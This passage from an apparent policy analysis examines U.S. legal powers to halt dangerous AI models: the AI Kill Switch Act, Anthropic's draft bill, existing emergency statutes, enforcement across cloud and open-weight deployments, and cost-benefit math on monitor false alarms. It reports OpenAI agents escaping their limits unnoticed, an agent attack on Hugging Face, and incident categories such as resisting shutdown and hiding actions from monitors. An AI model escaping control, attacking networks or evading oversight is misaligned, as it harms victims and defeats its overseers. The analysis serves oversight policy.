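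Any such law could also run into the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that restricting the open release of a model, or access to it over the internet, would be a prior restraint, a government block on speech before it happens. Courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints. This argument is a greater problem for a power to forbid releases than for an order to stop an agent that is breaking into computers.

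### Too few people and too little information

Critics can also argue that the main thing officials lack is the expertise to know when to order a shutdown. Lieu's bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security act through the director of CISA, but it provides no money to replace the staff the agency has lost.

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, described the wider shortage in an October letter to the White House, asking for more experts in AI and security at the Commerce Department's testing center and many more independent testers, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. The letter also cited revelations that OpenAI's agents might have escaped their limits tens of thousands of times over several months without the company's staff noticing. A federal official could not have ordered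 a halt to escapes that OpenAI itself had not noticed.

Congress could provide both the staff and the power, and Lieu's bill would help the government get information by letting CISA's director issue subpoenas and inspect companies. Staff also matter because, as Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest, a president who lacks capable civilian agencies may respond to a dangerous model by turning to the military or the intelligence services, or by imposing a sweeping ban because nobody has prepared anything more precise.

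For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), RAND asked 24 American specialists to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The participants considered incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary safety standards, the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

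The survey gives the critics some support but offers little evidence about emergencies. RAND asked participants how to encourage developers to make a catastrophe less likely, which is a different problem from stopping an agent that has already escaped. It polled them in January and February 2025, well before the Hugging Face attack, and they doubted that most of the 11 categories would work.

### What existing law could reach

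Existing emergency statutes could probably reach some AI developers, but none is well suited to ordering a shutdown. Just Security thinks the June order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. That law covers exports and foreigners' access, so it offers no direct way to cut off American users. The emergency economic powers that presidents use for sanctions require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and an American company's malfunctioning agent is a domestic one. The Defense Production Act's main powers had lapsed by November 2025. Even before that, the Institute for Law & AI considered it unlikely that a president would use them to restrict AI development, because recent administrations had used them to speed up production, not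 to prevent it. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) explains that a president can also take control of communications in wartime or a national emergency, and Gigafact notes that some people read this power as an internet "kill switch". The power might let a president cut a data center's connections, but Congress wrote it for telephones and radio, and the institute ranked it among the less promising options for AI.

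### The bills

The U.S. House version of the AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's thresholds, and *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a judge in Washington would make the decision.

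| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a halt | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| On what showing | A "covered incident" has already occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
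| For how long | The bill sets no limit | Presumably as long as the judge decides |
| With what review | The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, which does not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court | The judge decides before the halt |

Lieu's bill lets officials order a shutdown before they have to defend the decision. If the company asks for reconsideration and the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. A company that defies an order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. A developer that earned $80 million a day from a model might be tempted to keep running it, so the government's stronger tool could be asking a court to intervene, which the bill also allows.

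The bill covers incidents in which a system interferes with an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from a monitor, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also covers loss of control, which it defines loosely, but the secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing and, as Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers systems offered to third parties, while OpenAI had not released the research model. A lawyer might argue that the testing exclusion ended once the agents reached the open internet, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill. The text has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible, which may explain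 why the bill does not fit the attack.

Anthropic's draft demands much more evidence. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to the independent evaluators who check the developer's models, and would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, and would bar state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risks. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

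The June order would probably have failed under either proposal. Nobody had publicly shown that Fable had caused an incident, as Lieu's bill would require, or that it posed an imminent risk on the scale set in Anthropic's draft. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that future proposals would address some of the other complaints.

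Other proposals in Congress deal mainly with oversight before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, centers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Hashim considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft on audits and on blocking a model. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce. In the Senate, talks on another bill stalled in July, partly over whether Commerce should be able to seek court orders against developers, according to the market news service Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl.

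### Whether anyone could carry out the order

If an AI agent were breaking into other companies' networks and the government had the legal power to stop it, whether the government could do so would depend on where the model runs.

A developer that serves the model from machines it controls would receive the order and can stop all customer sessions within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But programs the agent had planted on victims' machines would keep running, and stolen passwords would still work. Experimental copies inside the company might also keep running unless the order named them. Lieu's bill would at least require the developer to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users, and confirm its compliance, which officials would then check.

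If customers run copies of a model at a cloud company, the developer may be able to cancel their licenses but not stop their machines. The shutdown order would have to go to the cloud company, and perhaps to each customer. Lieu's bill might cover a large cloud company that sells access to the model and earns $500 million from it. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, told TechTarget that the bill was aimed at developers and the first companies to build systems on their models, not ordinary business users. A mid-sized firm running a licensed copy on rented servers would probably not be covered.

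Copies at other cloud companies would keep running until officials found them. A cloud company might not know which of its customers were using the model, since it rents out machines without necessarily inspecting what they are used for. Shutting down a whole data center would stop every copy there, but it would also disrupt many businesses that had nothing to do with the agent.

If the developer has published the weights, an order could make it remove the official download, and similar orders could go to American websites and cloud companies that host copies. Copies that people had already downloaded to their own machines would keep running, including those abroad. Lieu's bill might not cover a publisher that gave the model away, although the bill would let Homeland Security revise its definitions after considering how companies release their weights. The Institute for Law & AI explains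 that export rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can download.

Officials would therefore need to act before the release, and Maldonado would place any testing requirements for open models at that stage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that users can remove a published model's safeguards, so testers would have to judge how dangerous the model would be without them. Without such tests, the government might try to ban the release of every worrying model.

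Maldonado also wants officials to show that open or foreign models do not already offer the same dangerous ability before they restrict an American company's model. This requirement makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who loses one model can switch to another. It makes much less sense for an agent that is attacking hospitals, because officials should stop the attack whether or not another model could do the same.

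### When a halt is worth its cost

A halt is worth ordering when:

chance of harm × loss averted > cost of halting

Suppose 4,000 businesses use an AI agent for purchasing, and officials suspect that it is about to corrupt their records. This would cause $800 million in damage. Shutting the agent off for a day would prevent all of it but cost $40 million in delayed orders and lost work. Since $40 million is 5 percent of $800 million, the shutdown's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of harm is above 5 percent. If officials put the chance at 20 percent, the shutdown would avert an expected loss of $160 million, four times its cost.

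The developer might expect to pay only $100 million of the damage and to lose $25 million by halting for the day, so its threshold for stopping would be a 25 percent chance of harm. At a 20 percent chance, it would keep the agent running even though stopping would be better for society as a whole. An order would be most useful in cases like this. Congress could also make such cases less common by increasing the developer's liability. If the developer had to pay $500 million of the damage, its threshold would fall to 5 percent and it should want to stop without an order.

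Because of false alarms, the chance of harm after an alarm is much lower than it first appears. In a hypothetical 1,000 checks of agents like this one, the agent is about to corrupt records in 10, and the monitors catch 9 of those. They also raise false alarms in 99 of the 990 harmless cases, so only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct. Halting the agent after an alarm would avert an expected loss of about $67 million, which still justifies the $40 million cost.

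If the monitors raised twice as many false alarms, only 9 alarms in 207, or about 4 percent, would be right. Officials would have less reason to trust an alarm, so the expected loss averted by halting the agent would fall to about $35 million. Halting would no longer be worth it, even though the agent would be just as dangerous.

A false alarm could also do lasting damage by making companies slower to report problems and customers slower to trust AI services. If each false alarm did another $40 million in damage this way, even the better monitors would not justify a halt, because its expected cost would rise to about $77 million, more than the $67 million in losses it would avert. This calculation puts numbers on the critics' argument about voluntary reports, but it depends heavily on the $40 million figure, which nobody has measured.

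Measures milder than a shutdown are easier to justify. Slowing the agent down so that people could check its largest orders might cost $5 million and prevent $500 million of the damage. It would then be worth doing if the probability of the damage were above 1 percent, and an alarm from either set of monitors would be enough to act on.

The calculation is less helpful for extreme disasters. If millions of lives could be lost, almost any chance of it would seem to justify a halt, and an official could defend nearly any order by imagining a terrible enough outcome. A law would need to require evidence for both the estimated chance and the size of the loss. Anthropic's requirement of an imminent risk does this, but its $1 billion minimum would rule out the $800 million case even if the harm were certain, unless the agent also threatened more than 50 people. Lieu's bill would make officials wait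 for an incident, and by then the agent might have corrupted many of the records.

The length of a halt matters as much as the decision to begin one. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). At $40 million a day, halting the purchasing agent for that long would cost $720 million and would be justified only if the chance of harm exceeded 90 percent. Officials could reasonably stop the agent for a day on an alarm that was probably false while they checked it. An order that expired after a few days unless a judge extended it would therefore work better than either proposal, because officials could act quickly but would need stronger evidence to keep the system off.
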